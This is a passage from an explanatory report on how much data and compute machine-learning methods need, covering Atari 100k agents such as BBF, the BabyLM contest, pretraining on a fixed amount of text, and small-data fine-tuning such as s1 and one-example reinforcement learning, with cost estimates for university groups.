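*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) introduced BBF, an agent that reached human level without EfficientZero's look-ahead search. Like DQN, BBF learns to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The team, from Google DeepMind, the Mila institute and the Université de Montréal, gave it a 15-layer network instead of the usual three layers and made each layer four times as wide.

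The performance of BBF's predecessor, SR-SPR, collapsed as its network grew. With so little data, a large network tends to fit its earliest experience too closely and then learns poorly from newer experience. BBF counters this by resetting its network every 40,000 updates. The reset gives the final layers random values and moves the earlier layers' values halfway towards random ones. The agent keeps its stored experience, so it can quickly relearn from a larger and more varied collection of games than it had at the start.

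BBF also uses a self-supervised loss similar to EfficientZero's, and performs substantially worse without it. To check that they had not simply tuned BBF to the 26 games, Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on 29 others. It still roughly matched DQN, which was trained on 500 times as much gameplay.

### Replay and the cost of an update

Agents such as DQN and BBF store their experience and train on it repeatedly. The replay ratio is the number of learning updates an agent makes for each step it takes in the game:

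updates = steps in the game × replay ratio

For each update, the agent usually draws a batch of stored steps, calculates the network's error on them and adjusts the parameters. Both agents in the comparison below use batches of 32.

| | DQN | BBF |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in each game | 50 million | 100,000 |
| Replay ratio | 0.25 | 8 |
| Updates | 12.5 million | 800,000 |
| Average uses of each step | 8 | 256 |

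BBF takes 500 times fewer steps than DQN but makes only about 16 times fewer updates, and each update takes more compute because the network is larger. Making every layer four times as wide multiplies most of the network's operations by about 16, since each layer has four times as many inputs and four times as many outputs. If BBF's network took about as much compute as DQN's before the widening, the widening would cancel all the compute saved by making fewer updates.

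In another experiment, Schwarzer and colleagues ran BBF for a million steps at a replay ratio of 2, which gave it ten times as many samples as the standard run but only 2.5 times as many updates. The measured compute rose 2.5-fold. Atari games take very little compute to simulate, so the total compute depends on the number of updates and hardly at all on the number of samples.

Researchers can therefore improve sample efficiency by using more compute. BBF's scores rise with its replay ratio, and Schwarzer and colleagues also publish results at a ratio of 2 for people who want to use less compute than a ratio of 8 requires. Hafner and colleagues also found that larger networks and more updates per step each reduced the practice DreamerV3 needed, though both took more compute.

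Even so, a run of BBF takes only about six hours on one GPU. The paper also reports ten hours on half an A100, which equals five A100-hours. A group with four A100s could train BBF once on each of the 26 games in about a day and a half.

Schwarzer and colleagues used 15 runs per game to test the effect of removing each component. At five A100-hours per run, testing one version of the agent this way would occupy four A100s for 20 days. Three runs per game would take four days but give less certain results. The team also suggests a smaller test, with 40,000 steps and a replay ratio of 2, that needs half an A100 for one hour per game.

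### Same samples, different compute

Atari 100k fixes the number of steps but not the compute used for training, which varies widely between agents. The figures for IRIS, SR-SPR and BBF come from Schwarzer and colleagues, and the others come from the agents' own developers.

| Agent | Hardware and time for one game | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | half an A100 for a week | 84 |
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs for 7 hours | 28 |
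| SR-SPR | a quarter of an A100 for 24 hours | 6 |
| BBF | half an A100 for 10 hours | 5 |
| DreamerV3 | one A100 for 0.1 days | 2.4 |

The table leaves out CPU requirements. BBF needs one CPU core, but Schwarzer and colleagues say EfficientZero needs about 512 as well as its four GPUs. A group with the right GPUs might therefore still be unable to run EfficientZero at full speed.

Not all newer agents need less compute. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) reports training times on a single RTX 3090 gaming card for two agents given the same two hours of play. DreamerV3 takes 4 to 4.5 hours per game, while DIAMOND, whose world model generates detailed game images, takes 145 to 150 hours. Training on all 26 games would take about five days with DreamerV3 and more than five months with DIAMOND.

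*Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) takes a cheaper approach by training one model on all 26 games. The model reaches 110.4% of the human score after about 3.5 hours of training per game on RTX 4090 gaming cards. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (May 2026) reported a new best interquartile mean on Atari 100k with a method built on Simulus, an earlier world-model agent. Seven years after SimPLe, researchers are still improving results on a benchmark that many university groups can afford.

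The low cost is part of the benchmark's appeal. Schwarzer and colleagues note that researchers have begun to prefer more realistic tests, but that these exclude most people outside a few well-funded laboratories. They suggest making Atari 100k harder instead, for example by adding the other 29 games. But a method that does well in two hours of Atari may still be of little use for anything else.

In simulated games, learning from fewer samples tends to reduce compute, but by much less than the fall in samples suggests. The same agent, DreamerV3, took 7.7 GPU-days with 200 million frames per game and about 0.1 with 400,000. The samples fell 500-fold but GPU time fell only about 77-fold, partly because Hafner and colleagues trained four times as much on each step in the shorter runs. The agent also played worse after the shorter runs, so the reduction in compute at equal performance would be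 even smaller.

Learning from fewer samples should save more compute when the simulator is slow. Minecraft runs slowly enough that Hafner and colleagues had DreamerV3 play 64 copies of the game at once on separate machines. Fewer steps would have directly reduced the compute needed to run the game, regardless of the number of updates.

### Robots

Collecting samples on a physical robot takes time and labor, even with unlimited compute. A robot that acts 20 times a second would need 29 days without a break to take DQN's 50 million steps, and 83 minutes to take BBF's 100,000. Nobody can speed the robot up, and collecting samples in parallel means buying more robots. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap add that someone has to keep a half-trained robot safe, put the objects back after each attempt and judge whether it succeeded. Several extra hours on a GPU would be worthwhile if they avoided a month of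 this work.

Most of the evidence here still comes from simulation. EfficientZero did well on three simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, with 100,000 steps each. Working from images, it performed about as well as an agent that received the objects' exact positions. DreamerV3 learned a larger set of simulated control tasks in 0.1 to 0.3 GPU-days per task, with a small network of 12 million parameters. A university group could easily run either experiment, but neither includes the problems of real robots, such as worn joints, changing light and objects that fall out of reach.

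Dreamer 4 is closer to what a robotics group would want because it learns from recordings alone. Recordings that include the exact actions are scarce, but when Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap gave it the actions for only 100 of its 2,541 hours of Minecraft video, it predicted the effects of new actions almost as well as when it had the actions for every hour. They also trained a version on video of real robots, and people could steer the robot in the model's simulation to pick up objects or turn over a bowl. This tested the model's predictions but not whether a real robot could learn from them.

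A university laboratory with one robot arm and four GPUs would benefit greatly from a method like BBF or DreamerV3 if the method worked as well on the arm as it does in simulation. Dreamer 4 would cause even less wear on the arm, but the laboratory would need someone else to train the world model.

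## Language models trained on a fixed amount of text

Developers of language models cannot produce more human writing by running a simulator. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by about 3% a year while pretraining compute grows fourfold. If both rates held for five years, compute would rise about 1,000-fold and text by 16%. Large companies therefore have a growing interest in methods that learn more from the same text.

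The web has far more text than most universities can afford to process. But experiments on a small, fixed amount of text can be cheap enough for a university to run, and academics have done much of this research.

### How loss depends on model size and data

Researchers usually measure pretraining by the model's loss on text it has not seen. They record the probability the model assigned to each token that came next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%.

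A common formula for the loss has separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is again the number of parameters, but D here counts only fresh tokens, each seen once. E is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because the next word is not always predictable. Researchers estimate A, B, a and b by training many models of different sizes and fitting the formula to their losses.

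Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted this formula to models with 14 million to 600 million parameters and found E = 1.35, A = 205, B = 16,597, a = 0.283 and b = 0.435. For a 300-million-parameter model and 200 million tokens, the model-size term is about 0.8 and the data term about 4.1. Doubling the model would lower the loss by 0.15, while doubling the text would lower it by 1.06. With 30 billion tokens, the data term falls to 0.46, and doubling the model would lower the loss more than doubling the text.

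The data term for 200 million tokens is probably too high. Qin and colleagues used batches of about 2 million tokens, so a model that reads 200 million tokens once gets only about 95 updates. Some of its loss comes from too few updates rather than too little text, and a second pass over the same text would reduce it.

When fresh text is plentiful, the formula shows how to divide a compute budget between N and D. The best-known answer, from the 2022 Chinchilla study, is about 20 tokens per parameter. When D cannot grow, the only way to use more compute under the formula is to make the model larger. The formula does not cover repeated text.

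### A child's hundred million words

People need far fewer words than models do to learn language. A child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024). A leading model trains on tens of trillions of tokens, at least 100,000 times as many.

One objection is that a child also has years of sight, sound and touch. A child may learn what a cup is by drinking from one and only later learn the word, while a model trained on text has to work out the meaning from other words. A post on LessWrong argues that a child's other sensory input, counted in tokens, would plausibly match or exceed the training data of a leading model. It also notes that evolution has shaped the brain in advance, whereas a network starts from random parameters.

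In a reply to the post, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes agreed that the comparison is hard to pin down, but did not think sensory data explained the gap. Byrnes estimated that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual. People born blind miss all of that visual data, yet they are about as capable as sighted people except at tasks that depend on sight. Hu and colleagues also note that blind children learn language largely without difficulty, although some studies link sight to faster learning.

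Blind children learn language, which is strong evidence that a learner does not need a huge stream of images to do so. Touch, action and conversation may still make a smaller contribution, and evolution may make a large one. The comparison with children therefore suggests that some kind of learner could be much more sample-efficient, but not that a transformer could be, or that such learning would take little compute.

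### The BabyLM Challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest in training language models on about as much text as a child hears. The first *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) had one track with a fixed set of 10 million words, one with a fixed set of 100 million, and a third that limited only the amount of text. The organisers wanted better models of how people learn language, and they wanted to open pretraining research to people outside what Hu and colleagues call "highly-funded industry labs".

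By that second measure the contest has done well. The 2024 round received 31 papers, and every participant came from a university or an independent research institution. MineRL's winners included company researchers.

A BabyLM entry also needs little compute. In 2025 the organisers trained a reference model with about 120 million parameters on 100 million words for ten epochs, processing 1.6 billion tokens in total. That takes 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule, or less than three hours on one A100 running at 40% of its rated speed. The reference model for the 10-million-word track would need about four minutes.

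#### What the models learned

One of the tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail and checks whether a model assigns the correct one a higher probability. Other tasks require further training on a particular skill, such as answering questions about a passage. The organisers also keep some tasks hidden until shortly before the deadline, so that entrants cannot tune their models to every test. By 2026, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), the tests also compared models with people, for instance on which words take longest to read and the order in which children learn words.

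After training on 100 million words, the best 2024 model scored 86.1% on the BLiMP grammar test, within 2.5 points of the human score. The organisers had removed test sentences containing words that were rare or absent in the training text, which may have made the test easier. Even so, a model can evidently learn most of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

Such a model learns much less about the world than about grammar. On EWoK, which tests everyday knowledge in the same two-choice format as the grammar test, most 2024 entries scored close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the best reached 58.4%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the training text may not contain the knowledge EWoK tests, or that current networks learn grammar more easily.

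#### The winning methods

ELC-BERT won both fixed-text tracks in 2023. It was a variant of LTG-BERT, a network designed for small amounts of text, and later work got similar scores from the unmodified LTG-BERT.

GPT-BERT, by two of the same researchers, won the 10- and 100-million-word tracks in 2024. Models like GPT learn to predict the next word from the words before it, while models like BERT learn to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. GPT-BERT trains one network to do both. Its developers shifted the fill-in predictions by one position to line them up with next-word predictions, and found that a mix of about seven parts fill-in training to one part next-word training worked well. Its average score in the 100-million-word track was 75.7, and the runner-up's was 67.8.

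The 2025 winners were more varied. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, list three:

- a diffusion language model, which learns to restore text after random words have been hidden;
- a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token;
- a model that learned by reinforcement learning from a larger model's feedback.

The third winner came from a new track in which models could learn from a teacher model such as Llama 3.1. Llama 3.1 was trained on far more than 100 million words, so this is a loose interpretation of the word limit. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of the teacher-trained entries beat those in the 100-million-word text track. No entry trained on both images and text has beaten the organisers' own image-and-text models.

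For 2026 the organisers moved both kinds of training into the main tracks and added a track that mixes English, Dutch and Chinese. They kept GPT-BERT as a reference model. One group of entrants that year had its models learn during training how to split words into pieces, instead of fixing the pieces beforehand.

Methods based on child development have done worse than engineering changes. Curriculum learning, which usually means starting with easier text, was again the most popular approach in 2024 and 2025, but in 2024 it was associated with slightly lower scores. Entries that built in linguistic knowledge scored about seven points lower than others, while new training objectives and better datasets were each associated with gains of four to five points. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) draw a similar conclusion from the first contest. Models can learn solid grammar from about as much text as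 a person encounters, but they do not yet learn it as people do.

#### Compute still mattered

After the 2023 contest, the organisers noticed that the best models had trained for many epochs. In 2024 they estimated each entry's training compute and compared it with the entry's score, adjusting for the track and type of network. Each one-unit increase in the logarithm of compute was associated with 2.7 more points. If they used natural logarithms, ten times the compute was associated with about six more points.

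The relationship may not be causal, since groups with more GPUs may also have had more experience or tried more settings. But it casts serious doubt on the hope that capping data will put rich and poor groups on equal terms. If compute is not capped too, a group with more GPUs can train for longer on the same text.

The organisers responded in 2025 by limiting the total number of words a model could read, including repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and 1 billion in the others. That usually means ten epochs. They reasoned that a child does not hear every sentence hundreds of times and that long training gives well-equipped groups an advantage. That year they found no "complete correlation" between compute and score. Because the limit narrowed the differences in compute between entries, we would expect a weaker correlation even if compute still helps.

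Choshen and colleagues admit that richer groups still have an advantage under the limit, since they can test more settings before choosing an entry. They considered capping compute itself but decided that having to count FLOP might discourage entrants. The limit they chose does at least allow a poorer group to reproduce the winning run.

### More compute for the same text

Kim and colleagues at Stanford asked how low a language model's loss could go with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on compute.

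The ordinary methods, training for longer and using larger models, soon stopped helping. With more passes over the text (epochs), the loss of a 300-million-parameter model fell and then rose again because the model began to overfit, memorising details of the training text that did not carry over to new text. Larger models also overfit. Even with the number of epochs chosen separately for each size, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75.

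#### Stronger regularisation

Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each update, so parameters stay large only if patterns that recur in the text keep reinforcing them. Developers commonly set the strength of weight decay to 0.1. With 200 million training tokens, the best value was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual setting, for the two largest.

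With weight decay, learning rate and epochs all tuned together, larger models were better at every size tested. The smaller models did best with 16 epochs and the larger ones with eight. The losses closely followed a curve:

L = 0.05/N^1.02 + 3.43

Here N is in billions of parameters. The largest model was 140 times bigger than Chinchilla's rule would recommend for so little text.

#### Why they compare limits

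Researchers normally compare two methods at the same compute. Kim and colleagues asked which would be better with unlimited compute, and that can be a different method. As N grows, the first term of their curve shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches 3.43. They use this limit, or asymptote, as the method's score.

Kim and colleagues also tried ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained separately from different random starting points. The settings that gave the best single model did not give the best large ensemble. For a large ensemble, each model should train for about twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so that it overfits a little. This may be because each model learns different features of the text, and averaging combines them.

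An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models reached a loss below 3.43, the estimated limit for a single model of any size. The estimated limit was 3.27 for an ensemble with an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models, and 3.17 when the size of the models was also unlimited.

To turn these losses into data savings, Kim and colleagues estimated how much text the ordinary method would need to do as well.

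| Method, on 200 million tokens | Estimated best loss | Data saving at the limit | Data saving of the best model trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.75 | none | none |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 3.43 | 2.29-fold | 2.09-fold |
| Strong weight decay, ensemble | 3.17 | 5.17-fold | 3.75-fold |

The 5.17-fold saving means that ordinary training would need just over a billion tokens to match the ensemble's limit. Nobody has trained an ensemble at that limit, because it would have infinitely many infinitely large members. The figure comes from fitting one set of curves to the limits of another, and each curve over model size is fitted to only four sizes. The 3.75-fold saving is more reliable because it comes from an actual ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models.

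#### Shrinking the ensemble

An ensemble takes a lot of compute to run because every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues avoided this by distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one. They trained eight 300-million-parameter models, had the ensemble generate text, and trained one new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original training text.

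The best single model of that size had a loss of 3.57, and the ensemble had 3.32. The new model was one-eighth the size of the ensemble and reached 3.36, keeping 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the single model. It also beat 3.43, the estimated limit for models trained directly on the text.

Distillation worked even with a single teacher that was the same size as the student and had seen no additional text. Earlier studies had found that models get worse when they train on their own output. Kim and colleagues think mixing in the real text prevented this.

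#### Other tests

The improvements carried over to three question-answering benchmarks, where the best ensemble beat the best ordinary model by 9% on average. Kim and colleagues chose their methods before looking at these benchmarks, which makes the result more convincing.

They also trained an existing model, Llama 3.2 3B, on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens scored 40.6% on average, compared with 39.2% for one model trained on all 73 billion. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data, but the comparison favors their method because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used an earlier team's settings. On the smaller dataset, reducing the batch size alone raised the average from 30.6% to 34.5%, so better settings might have helped the larger run too.

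### What such an experiment costs

One training pass of a 300-million-parameter model over 200 million tokens takes 6 × 300 million × 200 million = 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Training five such models for 16 passes each takes 80 times as much, or 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One A100 running at 40% of its rated speed would train all five in about 64 hours.

A small group can realistically reach 40% of a chip's peak speed. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) describes training a 135-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens with a single Nvidia L20 GPU in about 72 hours. Its fastest short tests reached about 51% of the chip's peak speed, and the average speed of the full run implies roughly 40%. The 64-hour estimate is still low, because the 6 × N × D rule leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another.

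The table gives the same calculation for larger versions of the experiment.

| Experiment | Compute (FLOP) | Time on four A100s |
|---|---|---|
| Five 300-million-parameter models, 16 epochs | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 16 hours |
| Five 1.4-billion-parameter models, 16 epochs | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 3 days |
| Five models at each of four sizes and four amounts of text, 16 epochs | 3.5 × 10²¹ | 82 days |

The last row approximates the models behind Kim and colleagues' ensemble curves but leaves out the search for good settings. A PhD student with four A100s could test one new idea against their results but would struggle to repeat the whole study. Kim's team, at Stanford, had free computing time from Google.

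Saving data this way takes a great deal of compute. The compute used for the smallest experiment could train one 300-million-parameter model in a single pass over 16 billion different tokens. Qin and colleagues' formula predicts a loss of about 2.8 for that model, well below 3.17, which Kim and colleagues estimate is the best possible loss on 200 million tokens. The two teams used different text, so the numbers are not exactly comparable, but the difference is large. A university that only wants the best model for its compute would do better to use more text.

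Capping the training text keeps experiments affordable because every run is small. Researchers can compare methods on the same 200 million tokens without processing trillions.

### The slowrun

In 2026, Vegesna and colleagues turned this kind of research into an open contest called *NanoGPT Slowrun*. Entrants train on the same 100 million tokens of web text with no limit on compute or time, and the lowest loss on new text wins. The name refers to an earlier "speedrun" contest, in which text is unlimited and the fastest training run wins.

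Kim and colleagues' ensembles became the method to beat. Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, trained eight 1.8-billion-parameter models for 32 epochs each as their baseline, 256 epochs in all, and then tried to use those epochs better. Their method has three parts:

1. Instead of training each model from scratch, they save many versions of the same one. Every two epochs, they raise the learning rate so that the model moves away from its current solution, then lower it so that the model settles into another, and save the result.
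2. Each new version also learns from the probabilities that the previous one assigned to every possible next token. These are more informative than the single correct token, because they indicate which wrong answers were nearly right.
3. They give each version a weight in the final average, chosen using a small set of text that none of the versions trained on.

The method matched the baseline's loss of 3.048 after about 56 epochs instead of 256. It reached a loss of 3.003 with the full 256 epochs and 2.987 with 960. Mandal and colleagues report a final data saving of 12.9-fold.

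That figure isn't directly comparable to Kim and colleagues' 5.17-fold, because the two have different starting points. Mandal and colleagues measure savings against the slowrun's starting model, and their ensemble baseline already saves about tenfold by that measure. The new method raises this to 12-fold with the same number of epochs. The gains on benchmarks are less certain, because accuracy rose by one to two points on three tests and each score has a standard error of about one point.

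Some universities can still manage this much training compute. By the usual rule for estimating it, 256 epochs take 2.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or a little over six days on four A100s at 40% of rated speed, and 960 epochs take 24 days. The best version takes much more compute to run than a single model, because it averages the predictions of 128 saved models.

The slowrun lets models train on the same text any number of times, so it gives groups with more compute the same advantage that BabyLM's organisers tried to limit. It allows this because its purpose is to find out what compute can achieve when text runs out.

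### Where the 2026 results disagree

#### Diffusion models

Several earlier studies found that diffusion language models learn more from limited text than ordinary ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, suspected that the ordinary models in those studies had too little regularisation. To test this, they trained 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens with different amounts of weight decay, a form of regularisation. With the usual amount, the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary model 3.88. With strong weight decay, both improved, and the ordinary model's loss was slightly lower, at 3.42 against 3.48 for the diffusion model.

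The earlier advantage therefore came mostly from a poorly tuned baseline. Still, when Xu and colleagues trained an ordinary model on each passage twice, once complete and once with random words hidden, the loss fell at every model size. They estimate that this helps as much as having about 1.3 times as much text. It requires two forward passes for each batch, so it saves text but not compute.

#### The formula for loss

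Xu and colleagues also argue that the standard formula fails when text is limited. Suppose someone trains the same model on 100 million tokens and then on 400 million. In the formula, E and the model-size term are the same in both cases, so the difference in loss depends only on the data terms and should be the same for small and large models. In their experiments the difference grew with model size, so large models lose more from a shortage of text. They propose another formula, SoftQ, in which model size and data interact. It fitted their results and those of Kim and colleagues better than the standard formula did.

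Qin and colleagues keep the two separate terms but change what counts as data:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(D + ηD′)^b

D′ is the number of extra tokens, which can be repeats or paraphrases of the original text. The factor η is the value of an extra token relative to a fresh one, ranging from 0 (worthless) to 1 (equally good). The formula reduces to the ordinary one when there are no extra tokens. With unlimited extra tokens, it gives the lowest loss a model of that size can reach with the original text. Because η depends on model size, the two approaches are more similar than they first appear.

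#### Whether the savings last

The most important disagreement is about scale. Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens, and estimated that ensembles reduced the amount of text needed at least fivefold each time. The fitted curves for ordinary training and for ensembles fall at nearly the same rate, which implies that the reduction would stay constant with any amount of text.

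Qin and colleagues found that extra tokens lose value as models and datasets grow. Their formula limits how much fresh text unlimited repetition can replace. With their constants, the limit is about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters and 12 billion tokens, and about a fifth of the original text for a model with 70 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. Although the decline is clear, the constants are uncertain, and the second figure is an extrapolation to a model more than 100 times larger than any they trained.

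Both teams could be right, because they measured different things. Qin and colleagues studied repetition and paraphrasing, while most of Kim and colleagues' saving came from combining stronger weight decay with ensembles. Kim and colleagues also let model size grow without limit, while Qin and colleagues asked what a model of a given size can learn. An ensemble experiment with 10 or 20 billion tokens would help settle the question, but it would need far more compute than most university groups have.

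### Training on artificial data first

If text is scarce, developers could also create training data that is not language. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on artificial sequences before it trains on ordinary text. Some sequences consist of brackets that must close in the right order, which might teach the model to keep track of nested structure. Others come from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule. Earlier studies reported that pre-pretraining improved perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss L, by up to 8.6%.

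Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that much of the benefit of artificial data depended on the network's random starting values. They repeated an experiment with cellular automata and got a 5.4% improvement. They then used smaller starting values for the part of the network that represents tokens. The networks trained with and without artificial data both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed.

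They also compared the methods at equal compute. A model that spent 1% to 10% of its training on artificial data never did better on ordinary text than one trained only on ordinary text, even when the latter read the same 100 million tokens repeatedly. The result also held for an 881-million-parameter model trained on 50 billion tokens.

Training on the artificial data in addition to the ordinary training did help with 50 million or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by 1 billion tokens. It may still be worth trying for someone with very little text and spare GPUs, such as a group working on a language with few written sources.

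Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, seem more optimistic. They trained two models together, one that writes short computer programs and one that learns to predict the programs' output. The first model earns reward for programs that extend what the second has recently learned. The second model never trains on natural data, yet its predictions of text, images, speech and music improve steadily with compute.

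The two papers are compatible. Cowsik and colleagues show that a model can learn something useful about text without training on any, while Stern and colleagues ask whether it would have learned more by training on text. However, Cowsik and colleagues used natural text and DNA sequences to choose their training settings, so some information about natural data entered the experiment.

### From millions of tokens to trillions

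Some abilities of large models do not appear at BabyLM's scale. The organisers wanted to test models by giving them instructions and examples in a prompt, but the models could not reliably learn from prompts. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the circuits needed for this formed only after a model had read 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, while BabyLM allows 1 billion words, including repeats. A university group could study grammar at this scale, but not how training methods affect learning from a prompt.

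Some small-scale findings have carried over to large models. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters, was a contribution to the speedrun contest, which uses eight H100s. METR (2026) reports that Chinese developers have since used it to train GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two very large open-weight models. Muon improves training speed rather than learning from limited text. Successes like this are also easier to notice than contributions that failed at scale.

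The benefit of paraphrasing the training text is harder to judge. Kim and colleagues report that developers of the strongest open models already train on rephrased text. Qin and colleagues predict that paraphrasing won't help models with 7 billion parameters or more, but they wrote their paraphrases with a model of only 1.7 billion parameters. A stronger model might produce text that a large model can still learn from.

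A group with a few GPUs can at least check whether a method's gain shrinks as the training text grows. Testing the method on 100 million, 400 million and 1.6 billion tokens, with models up to a few hundred million parameters, takes days or weeks on four A100s. If the gain has mostly disappeared by 1.6 billion tokens, as it had for artificial data, there is little reason to expect it at 10 trillion. If the gain holds steady, someone with a larger cluster has good reason to try the method.

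## Strong scores from small models and few examples

Some groups have reached competitive scores with far fewer examples or far smaller networks than the leading companies use. Each case shows that a given score is possible with that much data or a network of that size. It can't show how often such attempts succeed, since groups rarely publish their failures, or whether the system can do anything beyond the test.

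### A thousand worked solutions

In *s1* (January 2025), Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues tried to reproduce the abilities of OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked solutions. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours.

The team, mostly from Stanford and the University of Washington, collected 59,029 questions and had Google's Gemini write a solution to each. They dropped badly formatted questions and those that Qwen models could already solve. They then drew questions from 50 subject areas, favouring those with long solutions.

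They also found a simple way to make the model reason for longer, which they call budget forcing. When the model was about to stop, they blocked the stop signal and added the word "Wait", which often led it to check its work and correct a mistake. The table gives their comparison in percent.

| Model | Worked solutions | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | starting model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
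| s1 | 1,000 | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1 with budget forcing | 1,000 | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek's R1-distill | 800,000 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | not public | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

s1 beat o1-preview in mathematics but not in science. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so s1's best score means 17 correct answers. Training on all 59,000 solutions took 394 GPU-hours and gave one more correct answer than training on the chosen 1,000. With so few problems, the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the large one. R1-distill did better on all three tests, and Muennighoff and colleagues say it is an open question whether 1,000 examples could match it.

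A month later, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) reported in *LIMO* that a model trained on 817 solutions scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH. They compare the AIME score with 6.5% for an earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples. That comparison overstates LIMO's improvement, because Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 26.7% on AIME in the s1 tests without extra training.

Choosing the examples can take more compute than training on them. The LIMO team began with tens of millions of problems and used a 7-billion-parameter model to discard the easy ones. Writing just one 1,000-token answer to each of 10 million problems would take that model 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, more than five times what s1's seven GPU-hours of training could provide at the H100's full rated speed. Other groups can skip this step because both teams published their datasets.

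Memory is also an obstacle for university groups. Common training set-ups need about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 32-billion-parameter model needs about 512 gigabytes. Four large A100s have 320 gigabytes. A group with four of them would have to move some of the data to ordinary memory, as in Khandelwal and colleagues' tests, or use a smaller model.

### Why so few examples might be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned to reason from the trillions of tokens in its pretraining data, and that the 1,000 examples only activated this ability. The LIMO team makes the same argument, and says the number of examples a model needs depends less on the task's difficulty than on how much relevant knowledge the model already has.

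The training solutions used for s1 support this explanation, because an automatic grader judged only 53.6% of them correct. So many wrong answers should have done serious damage if the model was learning new mathematics from them, but much less if it was learning to write long, careful solutions.

But if the explanation is right, the university team needed few examples only because Alibaba had already paid to pretrain the model on a huge amount of data. Most of the compute went into that pretraining. If the 32-billion-parameter model was trained on 10 trillion tokens, pretraining would have taken 1.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 70,000 times the most that s1's seven GPU-hours could have provided.

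Universities can still benefit from strong models as long as companies keep releasing the weights. According to Stanford HAI, the best open-weight model in March 2026 was about 3% behind the best closed one on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes. A group that starts from such a model can study post-training with relatively little compute, but it can't choose what the model learned in pretraining.

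### Reinforcement learning from one example

In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (April 2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, on a single problem about wind pressure on a sail. The model's score on MATH500 rose from 36.0% to 72.8%, close to the 73.6% it reached after training on 1,209 problems.

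The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program gives each a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The version the team used, called GRPO, then compares the answers with one another:

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from these answers.

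The model soon solved the sail problem almost every time, but its scores on other problems kept rising for more than a thousand further steps. Wang and colleagues explain that they also rewarded variety, which caused occasional mistakes that the model could still learn from.

Training on one example did not keep compute low. At each step, the model wrote eight answers to each of 128 copies of the problem, or 1,024 answers. Over 2,000 steps, that came to about 2 million answers. At 1,000 tokens per answer, generating and training on them would take about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, as much as s1's seven GPU-hours could provide at full speed. The team says the method "doesn't save (and maybe requires more) RL computation".

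They also found the problem by first training on all 1,209 problems and ranking them by how much the model's success rate on each one varied. This search may not have been necessary, since many other problems, each used alone, also raised the score by about 30 points. Each experiment ran on eight A100s, the upper end of what academics in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use.

#### How much of the gain was formatting

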